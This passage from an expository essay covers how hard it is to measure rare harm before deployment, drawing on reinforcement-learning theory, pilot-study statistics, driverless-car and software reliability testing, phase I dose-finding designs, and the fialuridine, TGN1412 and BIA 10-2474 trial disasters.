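One reply to all this is that a learner doesn't have to know how hard its environment is. Zurek and Chen (2025), in *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL*, give an algorithm that needs only about S·A·(H + 1)/ε² samples, the best possible rate, without knowing the span or estimating it. The algorithm works as follows:

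1. It uses a simulator to collect n samples of each action in each state, and builds a model of the environment from them.
2. It finds a good policy in the model for each of several planning horizons between √n and n steps.
3. For each horizon, it calculates a lower bound on the average reward of the policy it found and an upper bound on the average reward of any policy.
4. If the smallest gap between the two bounds is at most ε, it returns that policy. Otherwise, it doubles n and starts again.

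The algorithm only has to detect when it has finished. In the hospital with two wings, the gap can close even if the algorithm never identifies the better wing.

Zurek and Chen also give a version for a fixed amount of data that can take advantage of simple, nearly optimal policies. If the new wing yields 0.501 points a minute, the span is 50.6, but always working in the old wing loses only 0.001 points a minute and has a span of 0.5. This version is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the old-wing policy, with an error that depends on the smaller span. The official measure of difficulty, the span of 50.6, would have greatly exaggerated how hard it is to learn a good enough policy for this hospital.

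For a developer with a good simulator, this is a strong argument against measuring the span first. But it doesn't help a hospital decide whether to let the robot start, because the hospital needs to know beforehand whether learning will take six weeks or sixty years. With an adaptive learner, the hospital finds out how hard the environment was only after learning finishes, when the robot has already used the data and done any harm that came with collecting it.

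The hospital could instead decide in advance how much data to use. The algorithms for a fixed amount of data return a policy and a lower bound on its average reward, so the hospital could deploy the robot only if that bound is high enough. It would not need to measure difficulty to make this decision. However, this approach requires a simulator, and the bound covers reward but not harm.

Adapting without a simulator is much harder. Boone and Zhang's algorithm learns in the environment itself without knowing the span, but by Zurek and Chen's reading, it needs at least on the order of S⁴⁰·A²⁰·H¹⁰ steps before it achieves the best possible regret. With two states, two actions and a span of 1, that is about 10¹⁸ steps. The algorithm of Stradi and colleagues can adapt to an unknown safety margin only because it may break the limits while adapting.

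### Measuring harm without causing it

Some methods reduce the harm of measuring by choosing more carefully what to try, for example by testing safety separately from performance. Cai and Kandasamy (2025), in *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility*, give the example of scientists who can measure a drug's potency, solubility and toxicity in different experiments. The aim is to find the most potent drug that passes every safety test, or to establish that none does.

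Rejecting a drug as unsafe requires showing only that it exceeds one limit, so the number of trials needed is proportional to 1/g², where g is its largest excess over any limit. Accepting a drug as safe requires showing that it is below every limit, so the number of trials is proportional to the sum of 1/g² over all the limits, where g is its distance below each one. For example, accepting a drug that is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.25 below three limits takes 100 + 25 + 16 = 141 units of testing, while rejecting a drug that is 0.4 above one limit takes about 6. The method can also reject a drug because it is less potent than a safe one, possibly without finishing its toxicity tests.

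Cai and Kandasamy count tests, not injuries, but separate tests can be chosen to be harmless. An engineer could send a dummy cylinder up the ramp at night when nobody is around. If 30% of the dummies rolled off, the hospital would know enough to close the ramp to the robot. It would still not know how often someone stands at the bottom, or anything about harms that occur only when people are present, such as interruptions.

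A second method is to try only the cheap actions and infer the results of the rest. Lee and colleagues describe a way to test whether adding ambitious, expensive treatments would improve results, using data only from cheaper ones. They can do this because they assume that the same weights determine the rewards of both sets. With 10,000 measurements and an improvement of 0.1, the test takes about 10,000 trials of the cheap treatments, compared with a million for a standard regression. It also needs about a million records of situations in which nobody tried anything, which can be collected without harming anyone.

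In principle, a hospital could use the same idea to predict the danger of steep ramps from trips on gentle ones. But the low-risk trips have to vary in every respect that affects the danger. If they all follow level routes, the data contain no information about slopes. The hospital also can't check that the same weights apply to steep ramps without sending something up one.

The third method is to mix exploration with a policy that is already known to be safe. If the hospital knows such a policy and how much harm it does, another algorithm by Stradi and colleagues is very likely to keep expected harm within the limit in every run, including the first. Before the first run, it assumes that exploring will do the greatest possible harm, L, and uses the safe policy with probability

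(L − d) / (L − β),

where d is the harm limit and β is the average harm of the safe policy. Suppose each run is one day, the robot can interrupt staff at most 20 times a day, the limit is five and the safe policy causes three interruptions. The robot then uses the safe policy with probability 15/17, or 88%, and explores with probability 12%. If the safe policy causes four interruptions, the chance of exploring falls to 6%. As the algorithm learns which policies are safe, it can use the safe policy less.

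This keeps expected harm within the limit, although the harm on a day of exploration may still far exceed it. But to use the formula, the hospital has to know d − β, a lower bound on the safety margin. If doing nothing is harmless, β is zero and the hospital already knows d − β. Otherwise, it has to find a safe policy and measure its harm before it can safely measure anything else.

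## What a small pilot can and cannot show

A hospital that needs to find a safe policy and measure its harm will usually run a pilot. Statisticians and engineers have studied small trials for decades, mostly in medicine and aviation, and have found that short trials measure common events fairly well but rare ones very badly. Serious harm is usually rare, so a short pilot will usually measure it badly.

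### The rule of three

Suppose a robot makes n trips without hurting anyone. If its true chance of hurting someone is p on each trip, and the trips are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The hospital wants to know how large p could be before a clean record would have less than a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

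After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound p on the failure rate is about 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

After 30 patients without a serious side effect, the bound is about 10%. A drug that seriously harms one patient in 20 would harm no one in a trial of that size 21% of the time. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 300 patients without a serious side effect.

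A pilot of thirty trips would almost certainly include an injury on the oxygen ramp, where 30% of trips injure someone. But on a route that injures someone once in 1,000 trips, a pilot of the same size would have no injuries 97% of the time.

Under the same rule, a pilot of any length with no failures is compatible with a rate of three failures per period of that length. At that rate, a hospital's full deployment would have 300 failures if it made 100 times as many trips as the pilot. In the Moscow pilot, the robots in the busier hospital made 2,685 deliveries in three months. Even if none of those deliveries hurt anyone, the upper bound on the injury rate would be one per 895 deliveries, or 12 a year at the same pace.

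Pilots also tend to contain fewer independent trials than they seem to. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard correction for data that come in groups. The required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ICC,

where m is the number of observations in each group and ICC, the intracluster correlation, measures how alike they are. With groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95. If deliveries came in shifts of 20 with that correlation, 2,685 of them would be worth about 1,380 independent ones.

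For predicting how the robot will do in other hospitals, each hospital counts as one trial, and Moscow started with two. The approximation 3/n doesn't work for such a small n, but the exact formula gives 1 − √0.05, or 78%. So even if neither hospital had serious trouble, three-quarters of all the others still could.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

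Kalra and Paddock also worked out the mileage for two harder questions, and for more common kinds of harm:

| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below that of human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

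The figure in the second row is so much larger because the precision of a rate depends on the number of events, and estimating the rate to within 20% takes about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. The third row assumes an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the cars were only 5% safer than people, detecting that would take 215 billion miles.

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several US cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Over that distance, they had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, or about 3 instead of 58. But the company says this is still too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have been involved in only about three deaths over the same distance.

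The results for individual cities show how quickly the evidence thins out. Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes at all in three of them, so the rule of three applies:

| City | Million miles | Upper bound per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles, the clean record is strong evidence that the cars cause fewer serious injuries than human drivers do. A clean record is barely strong evidence in Austin, and it isn't strong evidence in Atlanta, because human drivers there would have had only about two such crashes over the same distance. But Atlanta's evidence on injuries of any severity is clear, with about 7 crashes compared with the 56 expected from human drivers.

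Waymo got these numbers from running a taxi service on public roads, not from a pilot, so it measured serious harm after deployment.

### Even odds of another clean period

Aircraft engineers faced this problem earlier, because regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The average wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years with one copy running continuously, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

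Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked instead what an observer should believe after a test with no failures. They start with an observer who knows almost nothing and treats every failure rate as equally plausible. If the system then runs for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

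t₀ / (t₀ + t).

For t = t₀, this is one half. A clean period therefore supports only even odds of another one as long.

If a robot gets through a three-month pilot without an accident, the formula gives it a 50% chance of going another three months without one, and a 90% chance of going another ten days. If the hospital then runs ten times as many robots, the chance of another three months without an accident falls to about 9%, even if each robot is as safe as before.

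Littlewood and Strigini admit that their ignorant observer is unrealistic, since nobody thinks a robot might have an accident every second. But they point out that classical methods usually give answers within a factor of ten of the Bayesian ones, and the gap between what tests can show and what regulators require is much larger than that.

Repairing each fault as it appears and predicting the improvement is of limited help, because the most common faults tend to show up first and later repairs improve reliability less. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend in six experimental programs to the reliability standard for aircraft, and estimated that finding the last bug that had to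 be fixed to meet it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

A repair can also introduce a new fault, perhaps a worse one, so the clean record from before the repair no longer fully applies. This is a serious problem for a robot that keeps learning after the pilot, because each update changes the policy that the pilot tested. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases, because each release has too few on its own, and checks each new release separately before using it. The combined record shows how safe the service has been, but the latest release could be worse than the average.

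### What could shorten the test

The Bayesian reply is that nobody starts from ignorance. A hospital that already has good reasons to think a robot is safe should need less testing to become confident. Littlewood and Strigini's general formula includes such reasons:

chance of a further time t without failure = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ,

where a and b describe what the observer believed before the test. If a is 1, b works like extra hours of clean testing that the observer has in effect already seen.

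Suppose the requirement is a 50% chance of lasting a million hours, and the test lasts 1,000 hours. With a = 1, b has to be 999,000 hours, so nearly all the confidence must come from somewhere other than the test. Changing a doesn't solve the problem. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who ends up 50% confident that the system will last a million hours had to be 46% confident at the start.

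A track record can justify some prior confidence. If a robot has worked safely in each of n earlier hospitals, and the new hospital's staff know nothing else about it, the chance that it will work safely there too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is 11 in 12, but the remaining 1-in-12 chance of trouble is far too high for oxygen deliveries.

The calculation also assumes that the new hospital resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the same software can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to describe the stress an environment puts on software well enough to predict reliability at one site from tests at another. With a good measure of environmental difficulty, a hospital could use evidence from other sites without assuming that all hospitals are alike.

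Engineers can also gain confidence in physical parts by overloading them. For example, they can load a trolley with twice the weight it will ever carry and push it up a steeper ramp than any in the building. If it stays upright, it will probably stay upright in normal use. Fewer such tests work for software, because it tends to fail on unusual combinations of events rather than under too much of one identifiable stress.

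Simulation can speed up testing when situations arise slowly in real life but a computer can run through them quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program that receives one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need 1.3 years of testing, compared with 1.14 million years for a flight controller that receives ten inputs a second. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) later agreed, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment presents the right situations and judges the results correctly. For example, after a billion simulated trips past simulated nurses, a hospital could still doubt whether real nurses behave the same way.

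It may be better to design the system so that the software doesn't need to be so reliable. Littlewood and Strigini's first article describes British guidelines for nuclear plants, under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reliability had to come from separate protections. By the rule of three, 30,000 tests without a failure are enough to support a claim of one in 10,000. A hospital could put a physical barrier across the ramp, so that patients' safety didn't depend on the robot never choosing the ramp. However, separate protections don't always fail independently, since a situation that is hard for one may be hard for the other.

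### Pilots as estimates of difficulty

Because a pilot can't measure rare injuries, a hospital might use it to measure how difficult the environment is instead. For example, the hospital could compare how often a robot interrupts staff in two wards, or how well the robot learns with and without a mentor. These quantities are never zero, so the rule of three no longer applies. But they vary a lot from day to day, so the problem is now noise in their averages.

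A common rule of thumb for pilots in medicine and education is 12 people per group. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference between two groups of 12 is

√(1/12 + 1/12) ≈ 0.41.

A 95% confidence interval therefore extends about 0.8 standard deviations on either side of the measured difference. That margin is as wide as a large effect by a common convention, which counts 0.2 standard deviations as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

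Suppose the robot interrupts staff once more per shift in ward A than in ward B, and the number of interruptions per shift has a standard deviation of 2 in each ward. The true standardized effect is then 0.5. A pilot with 12 shifts in each ward will often measure a difference between −0.6 and 2.6 interruptions per shift. About one such pilot in nine would rank the wards in the wrong order.

The error gets worse if the hospital uses the result to plan a larger trial. The usual aim is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of people or shifts needed in each group is about

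2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7/d²,

where d is the effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.5 needs 63 per group by this formula, or 64 with a small correction for not knowing the standard deviation. An effect of 0.8 needs 25, or 26 with the correction.

If the true effect is 0.5, a pilot with 12 per group has a 23% chance of measuring at least 0.8. A hospital that planned its main trial around 0.8 would use 26 shifts in each ward and have little more than a 40% chance of detecting the true effect. The pilot is just as likely to measure 0.2 or less. With a measurement of 0.2, the hospital would either plan for 393 shifts in each ward, six times as many as it needs, or give up.

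### The case against planning from pilot effects

In *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?*, Sim (2019) argues that researchers shouldn't use pilot effects to set the size of a trial, even if they could measure those effects well. The size should depend on the smallest difference that would matter to patients and doctors, which is a judgement rather than an estimate from data. If a hospital would rearrange its wards to avoid one interruption per shift but not half of one, the trial should be large enough to detect a reduction of one per shift, whatever the pilot found.

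Effect estimates from a pilot are also a poor basis for deciding whether to go ahead. Sim reports simulations by Westlund and Stuart in which researchers proceeded to a main trial if the pilot's estimate exceeded 0.25, the smallest effect that mattered. They proceeded in 19% of cases when the treatment did nothing, and in 43% when its true effect was 0.2, too small to matter. They wrongly stopped in 19% of cases when the true effect was 0.5, but in only 3% when it was 0.8. Such a pilot can therefore catch a large effect, but most doubtful cases are close to the threshold, where errors are more common.

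Deciding whether to run a main trial is still unreliable when the decision rests on a confidence interval instead of a single estimate. Sim simulated 20 pilots of 34 people, with a true effect well above the smallest worthwhile effect. If the whole interval had to lie above that minimum, 11 of the pilots led to a main trial. If the interval only had to include a worthwhile effect, all 20 did. The looser rule can also favor worse pilots, because a smaller pilot has a wider interval, which is more likely to include a worthwhile effect. Sim describes a real pilot of splints for 12 stroke survivors, in which the researchers applied the looser rule and recommended a main trial.

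*A tutorial on pilot studies* (Thabane, Ma and colleagues, 2010) likewise calls it dangerous to estimate treatment effects from pilots, but allows cautious use in planning, such as calculating the sample size for a range of possible effects. Sim doesn't object to looking at the results informally, or to combining them with strong evidence from elsewhere. This exception matters for safety, since a hospital shouldn't ignore two injuries in a robot's first 30 trips just because the sample is small.

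### Why promising pilots disappoint

Main trials are often run only after a promising pilot, and this selection alone makes their results worse on average than those of the pilots. Suppose many research teams run pilots with 12 people per group, the true effect is always 0.5, and only the teams that measure at least 0.5 go ahead. Half of them do, and their average estimate is 0.83. If their main trials then measure the effect exactly, the average falls to 0.5, a drop of 40%, even though the treatment and the patients haven't changed. If the true effect is 0.2, the pilots that pass average 0.74, and nearly three-quarters of the apparent effect disappears.

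Researchers who also use the pilot's estimate to choose the size of the main trial make this worse. As Sim points out, they calculate the size only when the estimate is high, so the main trial tends to be too small. Published results go through a similar selection. Naqvi and colleagues recommend treating published effects as upper limits, and planning from the lower end of the confidence interval if only one study is available.

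Other causes of error don't go away with a larger sample. Sim warns that a pilot's estimate may be biased unless the pilot has the same kind of patients as the main trial, comparable centres and similar compliance with the treatment. A pilot of hospital robots could easily fail to meet these conditions. The wards that volunteer are probably those where staff have time for a robot, and the manufacturer's engineers may follow it around. If an engineer prevents nine collisions out of ten, the pilot will record one collision where the full deployment would have ten. Kalra and Paddock describe a partial remedy used by makers of driverless cars. When a safety driver takes over, the developer works out afterwards whether the car would have crashed. A hospital could review each intervention by an engineer in the same way.

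Small groups can also differ by chance. Sim's example is a pilot for Achilles tendon pain with eight people in each group. One group had four men and the other seven, and patients had been in pain for an average of 23 months in one group and 14 in the other. Two wards in a robot pilot could differ just as much in staffing or visitors.

A small sample can also make a system look worse than it is. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the US road-safety research institute IIHS, found that over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. In Austin, where the sample was relatively small, they were in 4% more. Waymo's more recent figures for Austin, from 21 million miles, show 84% fewer crashes with injuries. The two analyses count different kinds of crash, so they don't prove that the early result was a fluke, but that result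 was weak evidence that Austin was unusually difficult.

### What pilots measure well

Pilots are much better at showing whether a plan is workable. Thabane and colleagues list what a pilot can measure, such as how many patients agree to take part, how many drop out, whether staff follow the instructions and whether equipment is available when needed. These events are usually common, so a modest sample is enough, and a bad result often suggests what to change.

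One recommendation is to set the criteria for success before the pilot starts. For example, a pilot for a trial of epidural anaesthesia in surgery would count as a success if each centre could recruit one patient a week, at least 70% of eligible patients joined, no more than 5% switched treatments and at least 95% completed the follow-up. Depending on the results, the researchers could stop, change the plan, continue under close monitoring or continue as planned.

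Even these measurements need a reasonable sample. In another example from Thabane and colleagues, a main trial is feasible if staff complete a form for at least 70% of patients, and the researchers expect 75%. The paper puts the required sample at 75 patients or more, but its formula gives about 288 for a margin of five percentage points. With 75 patients, the margin is about ten points, so a 75% completion rate in the pilot would be compatible with a true rate of 65%, below the 70% threshold.

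A small pilot can also estimate variability, which affects how long any later trial must run. A hospital that knows how much daily interruptions vary can calculate how many days it would take to measure a safety margin of one. The estimate is rough, since with 24 observations in two groups the true standard deviation could be about 40% higher. But Sim argues that this error is less harmful than an error in the estimated effect, because researchers can add a safety allowance at the start and correct the sample size as data come in. An error in the estimated effect could lead them to abandon the main trial, which is harder to reverse.

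For a learning robot, the most valuable use of a pilot may be to check whether the hospital can observe harm. Suppose an observer follows the robot, counts 50 occasions on which it gets in someone's way, and finds that staff reported 10 of them. The reporting rate is 20%, give or take 11 percentage points. The hospital would know that its incident reports miss too much harm for the robot to learn from. It could fix this before the main deployment, for instance by adding a button that staff can press as the robot passes.

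## Dose-finding trials

Drug developers can only find out how much of a new drug people tolerate by giving it to people. A phase I trial, the first test of a drug in humans, is therefore a safe learning problem. The actions are a few dose levels, and the harm to limit is *dose-limiting toxicity* (DLT), a side effect too severe to accept in more than a stated share of patients.

Aziz, Kaufmann and Riviere (2019), in *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Trials*, define the *maximum tolerated dose* as the dose k that minimises

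|θ − p(k)|,

where p(k) is the chance of a DLT at dose k and θ is a target that doctors set before the trial. Most trials have between three and ten doses and a target between 20% and 35%.

A target of 30% would be unacceptable for a delivery robot, but it can be justified in phase I cancer trials because the patients have a life-threatening disease and many cancer drugs work better at higher doses. A patient on a very low dose takes an experimental drug with little hope of benefit. Researchers usually test drugs for milder conditions on healthy volunteers first, and hope to cause them no serious harm.

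### Climbing from dose to dose

The best-known rule for raising the dose is the 3+3 rule:

1. Give the lowest dose to three patients.
2. If none of them has a DLT, give the next dose up to three new patients.
3. If one of the three has a DLT, give the same dose to three more. Move up only if none of those three has one.
4. If two or more patients at a dose have DLTs, stop climbing and recommend the dose below, usually after treating six patients there.

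Anyone can follow this without a computer, but it is a blunt test. The chance of moving up from a dose with a DLT risk of p is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)⁵.

The chance that the rule climbs past a dose is 91% if the dose's risk of harm is 10%, 49% if the risk is 30%, and 17% if it is 50%. If the target risk is 30%, the rule will about half the time reject a dose that is exactly on target, and about one time in six it will climb past a dose that harms half of all patients.

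The continual reassessment method uses the results from every dose to estimate the risk at all of them. Chen, Mozgunov and colleagues (2026), in *Early Phase Dose‐Finding Designs for CAR‐T Cell Therapies*, use a common version with the formula

p(k) = α(k)^exp(a),

where α(k) is the researchers' initial guess of the risk at dose k, and a is a single number that the trial has to estimate. The method works as follows:

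1. Before the trial, guess the risk at each dose, and start with a close to zero, so that the formula reproduces the guesses.
2. Treat the first patients, normally at the lowest dose.
3. Use Bayes' theorem to update a, and recalculate the risk at every dose.
4. Give the next patients the dose with an estimated risk closest to the target.
5. Repeat until the planned number of patients is reached or every dose looks unsafe.

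Suppose the initial guesses for four doses are 10%, 20%, 30% and 45%. If early patients have many DLTs and exp(a) falls to 0.7, the estimates rise to 20%, 32%, 43% and 57%, so the next patients get the second dose. If early patients instead have few DLTs and exp(a) rises to 1.4, the estimates fall to 4%, 11%, 19% and 33%, and the fourth dose looks best.

Trials usually add safety limits on dose increases. *Practical recommendations for implementing a Bayesian adaptive phase I design* (Ewings, Saunders and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of molnupiravir, a Covid-19 drug, at four doses from 300 to 800 mg twice a day. The researchers aimed for a DLT risk 20 percentage points above that of standard care. Their model excluded any dose with at least a 25% probability of raising the risk by 30 points or more, and no increase could more than double the dose. In each group of six patients, two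 received standard care instead of the drug, because early in the pandemic doctors couldn't reliably tell side effects from symptoms of Covid-19.

### Steep and flat curves

How hard it is to find the right dose depends mostly on how quickly risk changes between doses. Suppose the target risk is 30% and the middle of three doses has exactly that risk. The three risks might be 10%, 30% and 50% on a steep curve, or 25%, 30% and 35% on a flat one.

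The number of patients needed to tell a dose's risk from the target grows as 1/gap², where the gap is the difference between the two risks. The same scaling applies to the cost gaps of unsafe actions. A gap of 0.05 therefore takes (0.20/0.05)² = 16 times as many patients as a gap of 0.20. Near a risk of 30%, about 21 patients must receive the same dose for the gap of 0.20 on the steep curve to equal two standard errors, compared with 336 for the gap of 0.05 on the flat curve.

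Aziz and colleagues prove a similar result for a learner that picks each dose with the probability that it is the right one. In a long trial of n patients, the number who get a particular wrong dose is at most about log(n)/kl, where kl measures how quickly the results at that dose diverge from those at the right one. For a dose with a risk of 50%, kl is 0.087, and for one with a risk of 35% it is 0.0058, so the bound is 15 times higher for the 35% dose. The bound is no use for a trial of normal size, because with 36 patients the limit for the 50% dose is 41, more than the number of patients in the trial.

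### The benchmark

O'Quigley, Paoletti and Maccario proposed the field's own measure of difficulty in 2002. It is the success rate of an imaginary trial that can observe every patient at every dose. Mozgunov, Jaki and Paoletti (2017), in *A Benchmark for Dose Finding Studies with Continuous Outcomes*, describe the calculation:

1. Choose a scenario, meaning the true risk at each dose.
2. Give each simulated patient a hidden tolerance, a random number between 0 and 1. The patient has a DLT at every dose with a risk above that number. A patient with a tolerance of 0.4 can take a dose with a risk of 30% but not one with a risk of 50%.
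3. For each dose, count the share of patients who would have a DLT.
4. Select the dose with a share closest to the target.
5. Repeat this for thousands of simulated trials, and record how often the selection is correct.

A real patient receives one dose and reveals only whether that dose was too much. The benchmark uses far more information from the same number of patients, so its success rate serves as a ceiling on the success rates of real designs.

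With 36 patients, the ceiling is 88% for the steep curve and 30% for the flat one, by a rough calculation. So on the flat curve, even the imaginary trial does no better than picking one of the three doses at random. With 576 patients, sixteen times as many, the ceiling on the flat curve rises to about 82%. But a wrong choice on the flat curve changes the risk by only five percentage points, so a low ceiling doesn't mean that a mistake would be dangerous.

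### How close real designs come

Mukherjee, Takeda and Wason (2026), in *Optimal Biological Dose Combination Finding*, measured how far designs fall short of such a ceiling in a harder problem. They simulated trials of two cancer drugs given together, each at one of four doses, for 16 possible combinations. Each trial used 36 patients to look for the combination with the best balance of benefit and toxicity. Unlike the 2002 benchmark, their ceiling is the success rate of a trial whose designers know beforehand which combinations are acceptable and divide the patients evenly among them.

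| Scenario | Ceiling | Best design | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit and toxicity both rise with dose | 20.2% | 5.9% | 29% |
| Benefit levels off | 12.3% | 3.1% | 25% |
| The drugs interfere at middle doses | 34.3% | 20.2% | 59% |
| Only the lowest doses are safe | 26.5% | 14.1% | 53% |

The ceilings are low partly because the best combinations are almost equally good. In the first two scenarios, the top two differ by only 0.005 to 0.02 on a scale where one extra response per patient is worth 1. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the rest of the shortfall to the fact that a real trial must use patients to find out which combinations are acceptable and can only move between neighbouring ones.

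In a fifth scenario, every combination was too toxic, so the correct recommendation was none. A simple rule-based design made that recommendation in 94.5% of trials. The design that had come closest to the ceiling in three of the other four scenarios did so in 18.4%, and recommended a combination that was too toxic in the rest. The rule-based design was often too cautious in other scenarios, recommending nothing in up to 19% of trials where acceptable combinations existed. A design's share of the ceiling is therefore a poor guide to whether it will detect an unsafe drug.

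### Nobody knows the scenario beforehand

Anyone who knows the true curve can compute the benchmark without treating any patients. Researchers running a real trial don't know the curve, because the trial's purpose is to find part of it. Mozgunov and colleagues point out that designers usually test their methods on scenarios they chose themselves, and some scenarios are easier than others. Designers can use the benchmark to identify an easy scenario, but not to predict which scenario a new drug will match.

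Measuring the steepness first wouldn't help much. To learn whether the next dose up harms 35% or 50% of patients, researchers would have to give it to about 40 people, which is more than many trials enrol.

Earlier drugs of the same type can suggest the shape of a new drug's dose curves. Chen and colleagues cite a review of 39 trials of CAR-T cells, which are immune cells engineered to attack a cancer. In 26 of the trials, a higher dose had no detectable effect on the cells' activity against the cancer, and in the other 13, raising the dose increased activity only among the lower doses. Few patients had dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs), so the relationship between dose and toxicity was unclear. A team planning another CAR-T trial would have good reason to expect flat curves, but no such record exists for a drug that works in a new way.

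The benchmark also depends on when researchers stop counting harm. Cancer drugs are usually given in repeated cycles, but most phase I trials count only the DLTs in the first. *Dose Finding Studies for Therapies with Late-Onset Toxicities* (Barnett, Boix et al., 2021) cites a review of 445 patients in 36 trials, in which 57% of severe toxicities occurred after the first cycle. One remedy is a version of the continual reassessment method that gives partial weight to patients still under observation. If a patient has finished one of three cycles without a DLT, the model assumes that a third of the risk has passed. This is reasonable if the risk is spread evenly over the three cycles, but it can't account for harm that occurs after them.

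### Fialuridine, 1993

Fialuridine was a promising drug for hepatitis B. *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) reports that mice, rats, dogs, monkeys and woodchucks had tolerated doses a hundred times higher than those planned for people. In a pilot study, 43 patients took the drug for two or four weeks, and initial examinations showed no liver damage.

In the next trial, 15 patients were to take 0.1 or 0.25 mg per kilogram a day for 24 weeks. In the 13th week, one patient suddenly developed liver failure. The researchers stopped the drug for everyone, but the damage continued. Seven patients developed severe liver toxicity. Five of them died, and the other two survived only because they received transplants.

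The pilot had enough patients to reveal a danger this common, but it ended about nine weeks too early. If the drug had harmed seven in 15 patients within a month, a pilot of 43 would almost certainly have shown it. When researchers later gave fialuridine to infected woodchucks for longer, the animals looked well for eight weeks, then began to lose weight and show mitochondrial damage from the 12th week.

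### TGN1412, 2006

TeGenero designed the antibody TGN1412 to activate immune cells and hoped it would treat leukaemia and autoimmune disease. On 13 March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London received 0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight. By midnight, all six needed intensive care for multiple organ failure.

Accounts differ on how cautious that dose was. Attarwala describes it as 500 times smaller than the dose found safe in animals, while Sims, in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, gives a safety factor of 160. Both compare the human dose of 0.1 mg per kilogram with the 50 mg per kilogram that monkeys had tolerated. Attarwala's figure is the direct ratio of the two doses. Sims's figure uses a standard adjustment for body surface area, which converts the monkeys' dose to 16 mg per kilogram in humans.

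Either margin would have been ample if people had reacted like monkeys. The UK's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control (NIBSC), which studied the failure, found a subtle difference between human and monkey white blood cells and concluded that monkey studies would never have predicted the reaction. According to Pharmafile's *Closer scrutiny for high-risk clinical trials* (2006), the official inquiry by the Expert Scientific Group on Phase One Clinical Trials (2006) blamed the testing before the trial, even though that testing had met the regulations.

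Sims shows how a calculation based on human biology would have given a warning. The share of the target receptors that a drug occupies is roughly

C / (C + K),

where C is the drug's concentration in the blood and K is the concentration that fills half the receptors. A dose of 0.1 mg per kilogram gives a C of 18.7 nanomoles per litre, and K is 1.88, so the first dose filled about 90% of the receptors. That might be fine for a drug that blocks a receptor, but TGN1412 switched its receptors on. A dose of 0.001 mg per kilogram, a hundred times lower, would have filled less than 10%. Attarwala writes that the developers did take the least effective dose into account, which is hard to square with these numbers.

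The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) records that staff gave the first infusion at 08:00 and the sixth at 09:00, and that symptoms began one to two hours after dosing. If staff had waited two hours after the first infusion, they would probably have harmed one volunteer instead of six. The developers had named this type of reaction in their application but considered the risk low.

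### BIA 10-2474, 2016

BIA 10-2474, a drug from the Portuguese company Bial, blocked an enzyme that breaks down the body's own cannabis-like molecules. The trial in Rennes, France, raised doses slowly. *Acute Neurologic Disorder from an Inhibitor of Fatty Acid Amide Hydrolase* (Kerbrat, Ferré and colleagues, 2016) reports that 84 volunteers had taken single doses of up to 100 mg or repeated doses of up to 20 mg a day without a severe reaction. Six more then began taking 50 mg a day.

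The first of them fell ill on the fifth day. One volunteer died, and at least two others had bleeding and other damage in the brain that left them with memory or balance problems. Neither the animal toxicity studies nor the 100 mg single doses, which were twice the daily dose that proved fatal, had given a clear sign of this kind of injury. Five daily doses of 50 mg added up to 250 mg, a larger total than anyone had taken before.

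### Why animal data can be so far off

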